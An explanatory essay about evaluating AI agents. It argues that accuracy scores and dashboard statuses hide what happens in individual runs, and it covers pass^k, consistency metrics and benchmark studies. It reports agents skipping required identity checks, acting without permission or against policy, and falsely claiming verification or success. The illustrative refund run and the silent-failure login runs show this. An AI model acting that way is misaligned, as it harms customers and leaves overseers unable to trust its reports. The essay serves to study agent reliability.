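# Why accuracy figures and green dashboards do not show what an AI agent did in a particular run

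## What happens in an agent run, and what a score or a dashboard keeps of it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and handle paperwork. The people who buy, approve or audit these agents usually start with two pieces of evidence. The developer supplies an accuracy figure, such as 85%, which is the share of test attempts that were correct. The operator supplies a dashboard, where a green light typically means that attempts are finishing without technical errors and at normal cost.

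Accuracy scores and dashboards are both useful, but an accuracy of 85% is an average over many attempts, and a dashboard can stay green through almost any run that does not crash. Neither shows which records the agent opened in a particular attempt and in what order, which rules it broke along the way, or whether it did the job or found a way around it.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final answer. The trajectory is the sequence of steps the agent took, and the transcript is the stored record of the whole run. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks the run as passed or failed. Accuracy, also called pass rate or success rate, is the share of runs that the grader marks as passed.

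### The parts of a run

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, with grading at the end.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the list of tools, the conditions for stopping, and any standing instructions from the model's provider. These come from different sources, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, and they sometimes conflict. In one evaluation described by Kirgis and colleagues, the benchmark's prompt instructed the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Anyone checking whether an agent broke a rule first has to establish that the rule was among its inputs.

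The agent then works in a loop. At each step, the model generates text, often after some reasoning, that revises a plan, requests a tool call or gives an answer. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it and returns the result or error message to the model for the next step. The loop continues until the agent outputs that it is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Some runs take a few calls, while others take thousands and have sub-agents working on parallel branches.

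The final result of a run (an answer, a code patch or a changed database) goes to the grader. Some graders compare the result with an answer key, some run software tests, and some are LLM judges, which are language models that read the transcript and label it using a written rubric. Kirgis and colleagues warn that grading is a source of error, and they want the grader's input, rubric and decision stored in the log with the submission.

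The same run can pass or fail depending on the grader. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway. A comparison of the final database with the answer key fails the run. The conversation ended politely and smoothly, and an LLM judge passes it. A third check, which looks only at whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened, labels the run a "premature commitment". Across 2,160 runs, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time. A pass therefore means only that a particular grader passed the run, and a grader that reads the whole transcript does not necessarily catch more failures than one that checks only the final state.

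*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a transcript can hold: the task description, the prompts and instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, the tool calls and their results, the score, and metadata such as timestamps, error codes and the amount of text processed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 runs in which agents built on nine models attempted hacking exercises. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. Nobody reads that much before signing a contract, which is why averages and dashboards exist.

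### Two benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence about agents comes from two public test sets. In tau-bench Airline, which the company Sierra published in 2024, the agent works as an airline's customer service representative. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a policy document while it reads and changes a simulated booking database. The grade depends largely on whether the final database matches an answer key. A successor, τ²-bench, also covers retail and telecoms, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* corrected faulty tasks.

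SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from the 2,294 in *SWE-bench* (2023), which are real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the grader runs tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and the rest must still pass. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's advice to switch to the successor, SWE-bench Pro.

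### One refund, recorded three ways

The following run is invented. An airline's policy requires the agent to open the customer's profile and match the date of birth before any refund. It also requires that refunds for flights the airline cancelled go back to the card, not into a voucher. A customer writes in about a cancelled flight. The answer key lists one change to the database, a refund of $412 to the card that paid for the ticket, and at the end of the run the database contains exactly that change.

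The run counts as a 1 in the accuracy figure. In a test of 50 tasks with one run each, it adds two percentage points to the agent's score.

On the dashboard it is one row: completed, no errors, 48 seconds, seven cents. Everything is within limits and the light stays green.

The transcript, shortened, has seven entries.

| Entry | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer gives the name Dana Holt and a reservation number, asks for a refund, and supplies a new email address for the receipt. |
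| 2 | The agent opens the reservation and finds a $412 fare, a flight that the airline cancelled, and the card that paid. |
| 3 | The agent issues a $412 travel voucher. |
| 4 | The agent's reasoning notes that the policy requires a refund to the card. It withdraws the voucher. |
| 5 | The agent refunds $412 to the card. |
| 6 | The agent sends a receipt with the full itinerary to the new email address. |
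| 7 | The agent tells the customer that it has verified their details and that the money is on its way. |

The agent never opens the customer's profile. A reader can find the missing check only by comparing the steps with the policy, which is a reason to store the inputs along with the steps.

Entry 7 is also somewhat suspect. The agent writes that it has verified the customer, but the run contains no lookup to support this. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long sets of standing instructions, describes real agents that omit a required check and carry on as though it had passed. It ranks the agent's own report as the least reliable item in the trajectory, so an auditor who reads only the closing summary of a run can miss a skipped check.

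Much of this run could have been different and the score would still be 1. If the agent had checked the customer's identity after the refund, when the check protects nobody, the final database would be the same. It would also be the same if the agent had issued and withdrawn six vouchers instead of one. The score doesn't record the agent's stated reason for withdrawing the voucher, which is the only evidence that the agent had taken in at least part of the policy. The email changed nothing in the booking database, so the grader doesn't check it. But if the customer was not Dana Holt, the email may be the most harmful step in the run, because it gave a stranger her itinerary, while the refund went to her own card.

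The dashboard row omits all of this, and it doesn't show whether the refund was right. If the agent had refunded $4,120, the row could have looked the same. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines airline tasks from τ²-bench and finds that 78% of the observed failures are of this kind: the final database is wrong, no tool returns an error, and the agent may confidently report that the task is complete.

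Real scoring has the same gaps as the invented score. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that τ²-bench scores airline tasks on the final database and on certain facts the agent had to tell the customer. In the retail tasks, no scored assertion checks whether the agent authenticated the customer before acting or obtained a valid confirmation. An audit of 1,368 retail runs found three address changes that the agent made in the wrong order and two that it made without asking the customer first, all in runs that received full marks. These counts are small, but the score would have been the same with three hundred such changes, as long as each run ended in the right state.

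The customer got the right refund only because the customer was honest, and the agent did nothing to check the claim. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this pattern. In one of its cases, a customer said that a booking was made that morning, which would put it inside a 24-hour cancellation window, and the agent cancelled it without looking up the date. In another, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentioned being a Gold member, and nearly all the agents applied the member's price without looking up the membership.

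To count such cases, they turned the airline's policy into small programs, one set for each tool that changes the database. For every change an agent made, they replayed the matching program, noted what information it had to look up, and searched the earlier steps of the run for that lookup or an equivalent one. They counted the change as a near miss if they found none. Across six models, 8 to 17% of the successful runs that changed the database contained near misses. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes instead of runs, so its figures are not directly comparable. For a plain agent without added safeguards, it found that the share of changes in passing runs that lacked a required earlier lookup was 25.4% for the airline, 47.6% for retail and zero for telecoms. How often agents skip checks evidently depends a lot on the setting, so a buyer can't assume that a rate from one business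 applies to another.

Not every departure that a transcript reveals is serious, either. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) includes a real airline run with a perfect score, in which a customer has seven reservations and the agent correctly cancels two that clash with others. The paper's tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks the transcript against them. It found four messages that broke an explicit rule by combining a tool call with text to the customer, and four lapses of style. It also flagged that the agent did not look at the reservations again after cancelling them. That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the second look came from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated for the task, but checking again is still reasonable advice because a tool call can fail silently. These faults are much less serious than the refund to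 an unidentified customer, yet both runs score 1.

### From a score to a decision

A person who buys an agent because of its score is making three inferences, which Kirgis and colleagues separate: that the score reflects a capability, that the capability will make the agent useful in the real job, and that an agent with this capability will act safely. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

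Inferring capability from a score assumes that the agent passed by doing what the test was meant to measure. Some agents on SWE-bench did not, because the project's stored history gave them access to later versions of the code that already contained the fix. A score can also understate what an agent can do. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing software packages that the default scaffold lacked. In the refund run, the agent can evidently find a fare and pay it back, but the run doesn't show whether it can handle refund requests in general, including those it should refuse.

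Even a real capability may not carry over to the buyer's setting. Sierra tested voice agents from three providers on customer-service tasks, first with clean audio and then with accents, background noise, a poor phone line and callers who interrupt. Success rates fell from 31–51% to 26–38%. Often the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, failed to authenticate the caller, and could do nothing useful afterwards. A buyer who runs a call centre needs the lower figures, which the clean-audio average does not show.

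In the refund run, the inference that the agent acted safely is wrong. AISI notes that agents with similar average pass rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions, misreport progress or leave out important information. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured how often agents break rules even when they complete the task. Its agents deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers on behalf of simulated patients who need care, in 47 cases built from real ones. A program checks each action as it happens to see whether the agent has the necessary permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it uses, and whether the case forbids the action outright. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs. In 921 of them the agent achieved everything the patient needed, but in 254 of those, or 28%, it broke at least one rule. The most common fault, in 164 runs, was acting without a necessary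 permission.

The ranking of models shifts as well. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When a pass also required following the rules, both passed 52.5% of their runs. The margins of error on the 52.5% figures are more than ten points either way, so the exact tie is partly luck. Still, a buyer comparing the two on outcomes alone would have seen Opus 5 lead by more than fifteen points, a lead that disappears in these results once the rules count.

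## Working out what an accuracy figure implies for one run

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and every pass means the agent did the job properly. An accuracy of 80% then means that a run picked at random from the test has an 80% chance of having passed. A buyer usually cares about something narrower, such as whether the agent will handle the next refund request properly. The agent may fail the same fifth of its tasks every time, or it may fail each task a fifth of the time, so its chance of success on that request may be very different from 80%.

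### Two agents with the same score

Two agents, A and B, both have an accuracy of 80% on a test of ten tasks. Agent A always passes the same eight tasks and never passes the other two. Agent B passes each task 80% of the time.

Running the same task several times shows how consistently an agent passes it. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a task pass, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If p is the chance of passing a given task and the runs are independent, then pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The agent's overall pass^k and pass@k are the averages of these values over all tasks.

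Over five runs, Agent A passes eight tasks every time and fails the other two every time, so its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.80. Agent B's pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or nearly 1.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also measures outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.6², or 0.36. The chance that two runs of the same task end the same way is (1 + consistency) / 2, which is 100% for A and 68% for B.

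| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A and B are also the two extremes. Any agent with 80% accuracy has a pass^5 between 0.33 and 0.80, because spreading the same average unevenly over the tasks can only raise the average of p^5. A buyer who has only an accuracy figure can therefore calculate a floor for pass^k, which is the accuracy raised to the power k, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy itself, but can't tell where the agent falls between them.

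Which agent is better depends on the setting. With A, the operator can find the two bad tasks and give them to staff, and the agent will then never fail, but retrying those tasks with A is useless. B can fail at any task, but five attempts will almost always include a good result, which the operator can use if there is a reliable way to identify it, such as a thorough set of tests for a software patch. Customer service has no such check, so B can grant one customer's refund and refuse the next customer's identical request. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five, and they point to the legal risk of treating customers in the same position differently. That task would score 0.04 for consistency.

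### Estimating these figures from a handful of runs

Nobody knows p. Testers run each task n times, count c passes, and estimate from there. The obvious method is to raise c/n to the power k, but on average this overstates pass^k. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use the standard unbiased estimate instead:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

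Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two passes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 0.60, whereas squaring 4/5 would give 0.64. The estimate of pass^3 is 0.40, whereas cubing 4/5 would give 0.51. The formula needs at least k runs of every task, so a vendor who ran each task once cannot use it to estimate pass^2 or pass^k for any higher k.

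Outcome consistency has a similar problem, because a few runs often agree by luck. If testers run Agent B five times on each task and put the observed pass rates into the formula, they should expect about 0.488 instead of the true 0.36. The expected excess is (1 − true consistency) / K, where K is the number of runs per task, so for B it is 0.64 / 5, or 0.128. Even an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task, whose true consistency is zero, would average 0.20 over five runs. A buyer can remove the bias by computing (K × measured consistency − 1) / (K − 1), which brings 0.488 back to 0.36.

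Princeton's researchers chose this formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate a hypothetical population, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that carries the study's results. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a buyer is interested in runs that haven't happened yet, and the corrected figure is a better guide to those.

The current formula also replaced a faulty one, which gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed. Some pages still carry the old figures. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an outcome consistency of 0.538, which under the old formula means that all runs agreed on 14 of 26 tasks. For the same model at a different reasoning setting, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.795. This gap is not good evidence that more reasoning made the model less consistent, because the two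 pages use different formulas. Judging by the pass rates, they also use different numbers of runs, five per task in one case and three in the other, and three runs are more likely than five to agree by chance.

### Whose tasks went into the average

An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, its accuracy is 89.5% when nine tasks in ten are easy and 67.5% when half are. In the first mix, hard tasks are a tenth of the work but about 57% of the failures.

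A buyer can estimate an agent's accuracy on their own workload by asking the vendor for accuracy by type of task and weighting each figure by that type's share of the workload. If a company's simple requests already go to a web form, its agent will get mostly hard ones, and the vendor's overall figure could be far too high for that company.

The airline test is a real example, though its tasks differed in quality as well as difficulty. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" setting scores 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports 51.6% on all 50. If both figures come from the same runs, the choice of tasks accounts for the sixteen-point difference, and the model passed only about 34% on the faulty tasks.

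Removing the bad tasks leaves 26, which is a small sample. At 80% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone can be about eight points, and repeating each task doesn't reduce it much if the agent behaves like A. A difference of two or three points between models on this test is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Real agents lie between the extremes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a test in which the agent operates a desktop computer. In ten runs of each task, GPT-5 with a scaffold called Agent S3 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore passed about 42% of the tasks on some runs but not others, and failed the remaining 22% every time.

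They also report three-run figures for three models. The floor in this table is what pass^3 would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task, like Agent B. The ceiling is again the accuracy.

| Model | Floor for pass^3 | Measured pass^3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 19.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 13.1% | 35.7% | 50.8% |

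All three are nearer the ceiling, so they are more like A than B. (Most tasks also either always passed or always failed in an October 2026 study discussed later, under investigating one run.) This is moderately good news for a buyer, who can use a trial to find the tasks an agent always fails and avoid giving it those. Unstable tasks are a harder problem, because an agent can pass one in a demonstration and fail it the next day.

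Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, but this randomness does not fully explain why an agent's results differ between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set temperature to zero for three smaller models and also removed the variation that comes from processing several requests together. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. It was still well below accuracy for all three, so a vendor's assurance that its agent runs at temperature zero is little evidence that the agent will succeed consistently. Small differences in the environment also matter. Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% after cosmetic changes to the desktop.

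Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They drew the clarifications from the grading scripts, so an operator who doesn't know what the grader checks may see smaller gains. Still, some apparent unreliability comes from ambiguous requests, which an operator can clarify.

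### Consistency in the Princeton study

The revised paper by Rabanser and colleagues reports the broadest set of repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The protocol calls for five runs per task at temperature zero, except for reasoning models, which don't offer the setting and ran on their defaults. Each test used a single scaffold, and a different one might give different results.

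Besides outcome consistency, they measured whether an agent works the same way each time. For example, an agent might process the refund from the previous section in two different orders. In one run it opens the reservation, opens the customer's profile, issues the refund and sends the receipt. In another it swaps the middle two steps, issuing the refund before it opens the profile. Both runs leave the database in the same state, so outcome consistency is perfect.

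The first trajectory measure compares how often each kind of action occurs in different runs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are) over all pairs of runs. The two refund runs contain the same four actions, so they score 1.

The second trajectory measure compares order. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and again subtracts the average from 1. Turning one refund run into the other takes two substitutions in a list of four, so they score 0.5. The drop reflects an important difference, since the second run checks the customer too late, but the score doesn't show which run had the right order.

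Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs. For each, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then average the results and convert them to a scale where 1 means no variation. A score of 0.84 corresponds to a typical variation of about 17% of the mean, and 0.61 to about 49%.

The table gives the results for three of the newest models in the study. The GPT-5.5 results on τ-bench come from the Princeton tracker's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its GAIA results come from the tracker's *Benchmark* page, and the Gemini results come from the *Provider* page.

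| Model and test | Accuracy | Outcome | Kinds of action | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, airline | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
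| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

In every row, the agent is more consistent in the kinds of action it takes than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and interpret it as a weakness in planning. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because two runs can take the same actions in different orders but cannot have the same sequence if their actions differ. The low order scores still matter to an auditor. On GAIA, a typical pair of runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash differs in more than a third of the sequence, so one transcript is a poor guide to the steps in the next.

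The study's main conclusion is that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.2 appear to fit this pattern. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829.

The underlying counts are more encouraging. The published figures for both models fit three runs per task, not five. On that basis, GPT-5.2 passed 47 of 78 runs, and its three runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 62 runs, and its runs agreed on 21 tasks. The number of tasks passed all three times therefore rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. Outcome consistency barely reflects this improvement because it gives full marks both to tasks that always fail and to tasks that always pass. That is also why Claude 3 Haiku, which fails most tasks every time, has an outcome consistency of 0.761 in Princeton's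 *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* despite an accuracy of only 20.5%.

A buyer should therefore ask for pass^k alongside consistency. GPT-5.5's pass^3 score on this test improved from at most 50% to at least 69%, a real gain in dependability in the ordinary sense. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced, according to Princeton.

### Rephrased requests and unreliable tools

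An agent that does well on a test's exact wording may also do badly when the same tasks are worded the way people write. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rewrite each task five ways, keeping the meaning but adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They then divided accuracy on these versions by accuracy on the original tasks, capping the result at 1.

GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks and about 9% of its accuracy on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its accuracy on the airline tasks, so its 82.1% falls to roughly 69% when customers type carelessly. For a company whose customers write on their phones, 69% is the figure to plan with. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost nearly a third of its accuracy on GAIA.

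The agents seemed to cope much better when the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed data formats and the names of tool parameters. Most scores were close to 1. However, the fault test exposed the agents to few errors. It selected 20% of calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries each of these calls up to three times, with a growing chance of success. Those chances imply that only about 2% of all calls reach the agent as errors. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a week when a booking system keeps going down.

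### Whether the agent can tell when it has failed

Average accuracy would matter less if an agent could identify which of its runs had gone wrong, because the operator could then send the doubtful ones to a person. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, with the whole conversation still in its context.

They scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether runs with a stated confidence of 80% pass about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures how often a passing run gets a higher confidence than a failing run, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can do well on one measure but not the other. If it has an accuracy of 80% and reports 80% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which runs failed.

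Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved reliably and has sometimes worsened. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash is far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.2% against 46.7%) and better calibrated (0.79 against 0.63), but its discrimination is lower (0.57 against 0.77). On the airline tasks, its discrimination is 0.52. If staff reviewed the less confident half of those airline runs, they would catch little more than half of the failures, about as many as if they had picked the runs at random.

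GPT-5.5 does better, with 0.72 on the airline tasks and 0.76 on GAIA. That is good enough to help decide which runs to review first, but many failing runs still get higher confidence than passing ones. The airline figures are based on few failures, since the test has only 26 tasks and the agents passed about four-fifths of the runs. More elaborate methods, such as having a separate model judge the transcript, might work better. The researchers chose self-assessment because anyone who rents a model through a standard interface can use it.

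### When the average is enough

For some jobs, accuracy is the right figure and most of the above is unnecessary. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 receipts a month into expense categories, the bookkeeping software flags every mistake, and a clerk fixes each one for 50 cents. At 80% accuracy, the company should expect 2,000 mistakes a month, which would cost $1,000 to fix. If the mistakes are independent, the count will rarely be off by more than about 80. As long as the mix of receipts stays the same, the budget doesn't depend on whether the agent resembles A or B.

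This works because the runs are many, low-stakes, independent and reversible. If any of these conditions fails, the average is no longer enough. A company with five important runs a month can't rely on good and bad luck evening out. If a large supplier changes the layout of its receipts, thousands of runs may fail together, and the margin of 80 no longer applies. Nobody can take back an itinerary sent to a stranger, though the refund to Dana Holt's card could perhaps be recovered.

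Human review can also make an imperfect average acceptable. Princeton's *Key Findings* distinguishes coding assistants, whose output a person checks before using it, from agents that act alone in customer service or on a database. Moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant, but *Key Findings* considers 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent acting alone. That seems right as a rule of thumb, although it assumes that the reviewer can see the fault. Someone who reviewed only the final result would have approved the refund run.

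Until agents succeed every time, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. A more general defence of accuracy is that reliability will follow from capability and so needs no separate measurement. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that always succeeds is consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder tests as agents improve.

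At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, while at 99% it must be between 0.95 and 0.99. Higher accuracy therefore removes most of the uncertainty over a few runs, but over a hundred runs of the same task, 99% accuracy is compatible with a pass^100 anywhere from 0.37 to 0.99. Anyone assessing an agent that handles the same request all day needs the repeated-run figure, even when the agent's accuracy is excellent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result also shows that high accuracy on the test's own wording does not guarantee high accuracy on rephrased requests.

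Other critics object that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a bad one, and an agent that can try a different route may cope better when the usual one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users weight the measures for their own purposes or leave some out. Regulated work shouldn't treat consistency as a goal in itself either, because an agent that skips the identity check in the same way in every run would get full marks for consistency in both the kinds of action it takes and their order.

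## Checking what a green status measured

Testers can repeat a run five times and compare the results, but an operator with an agent in production usually sees each request once and relies on the dashboard to tell whether it went well. "Success" on a dashboard can refer to four different facts, and the label rarely shows which.

### Four things a dashboard may call success

| What the light means | Source of the signal | What can go wrong while it stays green |
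|---|---|---|
| The service responded | A web server or the model provider's interface, which returns a status code | The response is empty, out of date or wrong |
| The run ended without an error | The scaffold, or the platform that hosts it | The agent gave up, did half the job or did the wrong job |
| The agent reported that it had finished | The model | The agent misread the result or never looked at it |
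| An independent check confirmed the result | A test, a database comparison or a person, none of which relies on the agent's account | Anything the check doesn't cover, such as a broken rule along the way |

Many booking systems respond to a request for a nonexistent reservation with an empty list and the same status code as a successful lookup. The scaffold can detect whether the loop crashed, but it has no information about the task. The model has that information, but its work is what is being checked. Only the fourth signal comes from a source that could show the agent was wrong, and even that signal would have counted the refund to the unidentified customer as a pass.

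Some vendors explain what their run statuses measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run a saved prompt on a schedule on Anthropic's servers. The list of past runs marks failed runs "Error" and cancelled runs "Cancelled"; successful runs get neither label. Anthropic's documentation explains that these outcomes describe "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work your prompt describes". An earlier version of the page, from when Anthropic called these tasks "routines", defined a green status as meaning that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error. Blocked network requests, missing connections to other services and unfinished work appear only in the transcript.

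Suppose someone schedules a nightly task to collect prices from a supplier's website. The default environment lets the agent reach only a fixed list of sites, and the supplier's isn't on it. The request fails, and Claude accurately reports that it couldn't get the prices. The run still counts as a success, so the operator will miss the failure unless someone opens the run.

The count of successes can also change for reasons unrelated to the work. If a user archives the session of a successful run, the run's status changes to "Cancelled". If the account's connection to the code on GitHub expires, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns itself off. A chart of failed runs could stay at zero throughout, so an operator should also track how many runs were due.

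### Asking the agent whether it succeeded

One developer tested how reliable an agent's own reports are by having a browser agent log in to a practice website. Instead of using the agent's report, the test software checked whether the final page showed a "Logout" link in place of "Login", which meant that the login had worked. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, 34 of 89 runs were silent failures, meaning that the run ended normally and the agent reported success but had not done the task.

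In these runs the agent typed the username and password, clicked the login button and correctly noted that the Logout link meant the login had succeeded. Then it clicked the Logout link. In one run, the agent's closing report gave the Login link, which had just reappeared, as proof that it had logged in.

The 38% rate comes from one Llama model on a three-step task and varied between sessions from 10% to 60%, so it is not a general figure for browser agents. Two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, passed the same task in all 20 of their runs. The service that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn it, so the developer cannot repeat the experiment there. The model's weights are public, so someone could try it elsewhere.

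The developer then ran Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b on four tasks, for a total of 160 runs. The check found 91 silent failures, and no agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs. Nearly all the runs on two of the tasks failed, so the total depends heavily on which tasks the developer picked. But when the developer cut off the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Operators should therefore treat an agent's report of success as much weaker evidence than its report of failure.

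### Finished patches that fail the tests

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) is a larger study of the gap between finishing a task and succeeding at it. It covers 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, all using the same minimal scaffold. The main comparison uses 1,000 of these runs, in which four models attempted every task five times. Mehta counted a run as submitted if the agent returned a non-empty patch, and as resolved if the patch passed the project's tests.

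| Model | Runs submitted | Runs resolved | Share of submitted patches that passed | Tasks with five submitted patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 |

Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. Better models have replaced all of them, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current agent will do.

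The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often a "patch submitted" light meant a working patch. For Gemini it was about 71% of the time, and for GPT-5 less than half. An operator who chose between the two by submissions would have preferred GPT-5. Gemini's lead in resolved runs is less certain, because the margins of error overlap (42–56% against 36–52%), but the gap between GPT-5's 100% submission rate and its 44% resolution rate is far too large to be luck.

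Mehta focuses most on the last column, which covers tasks where an agent submitted a patch in all five runs and was wrong each time. These tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failing runs and 80% of Llama's. A monitor that checks for a patch would have missed all of GPT-5's failures, because GPT-5 always submitted one. An operator could not have exposed 68% of them by running the task again, since all five runs gave wrong answers.

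Mehta's explanation is that the agent settles on a wrong reading of the bug report and returns to it each time. In one task, a Python library for astronomy silently converted a user's data into a different type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it. It spent 30 to 50 steps per run, and none of the five patches it submitted passed. GPT-5 misread the task the same way, in about seven steps.

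The patches give some support to this account. For tasks that GPT-5 always got wrong, the textual overlap between its patches averaged 0.27, against 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. This difference is weak evidence, because two attempts at the same bug will naturally touch the same code, and 0.27 is far from the "nearly identical" patches that Mehta describes. Similarity in meaning was 0.85, against 0.53 for unrelated tasks, so the agents evidently repeat the same general idea, even if the text differs.

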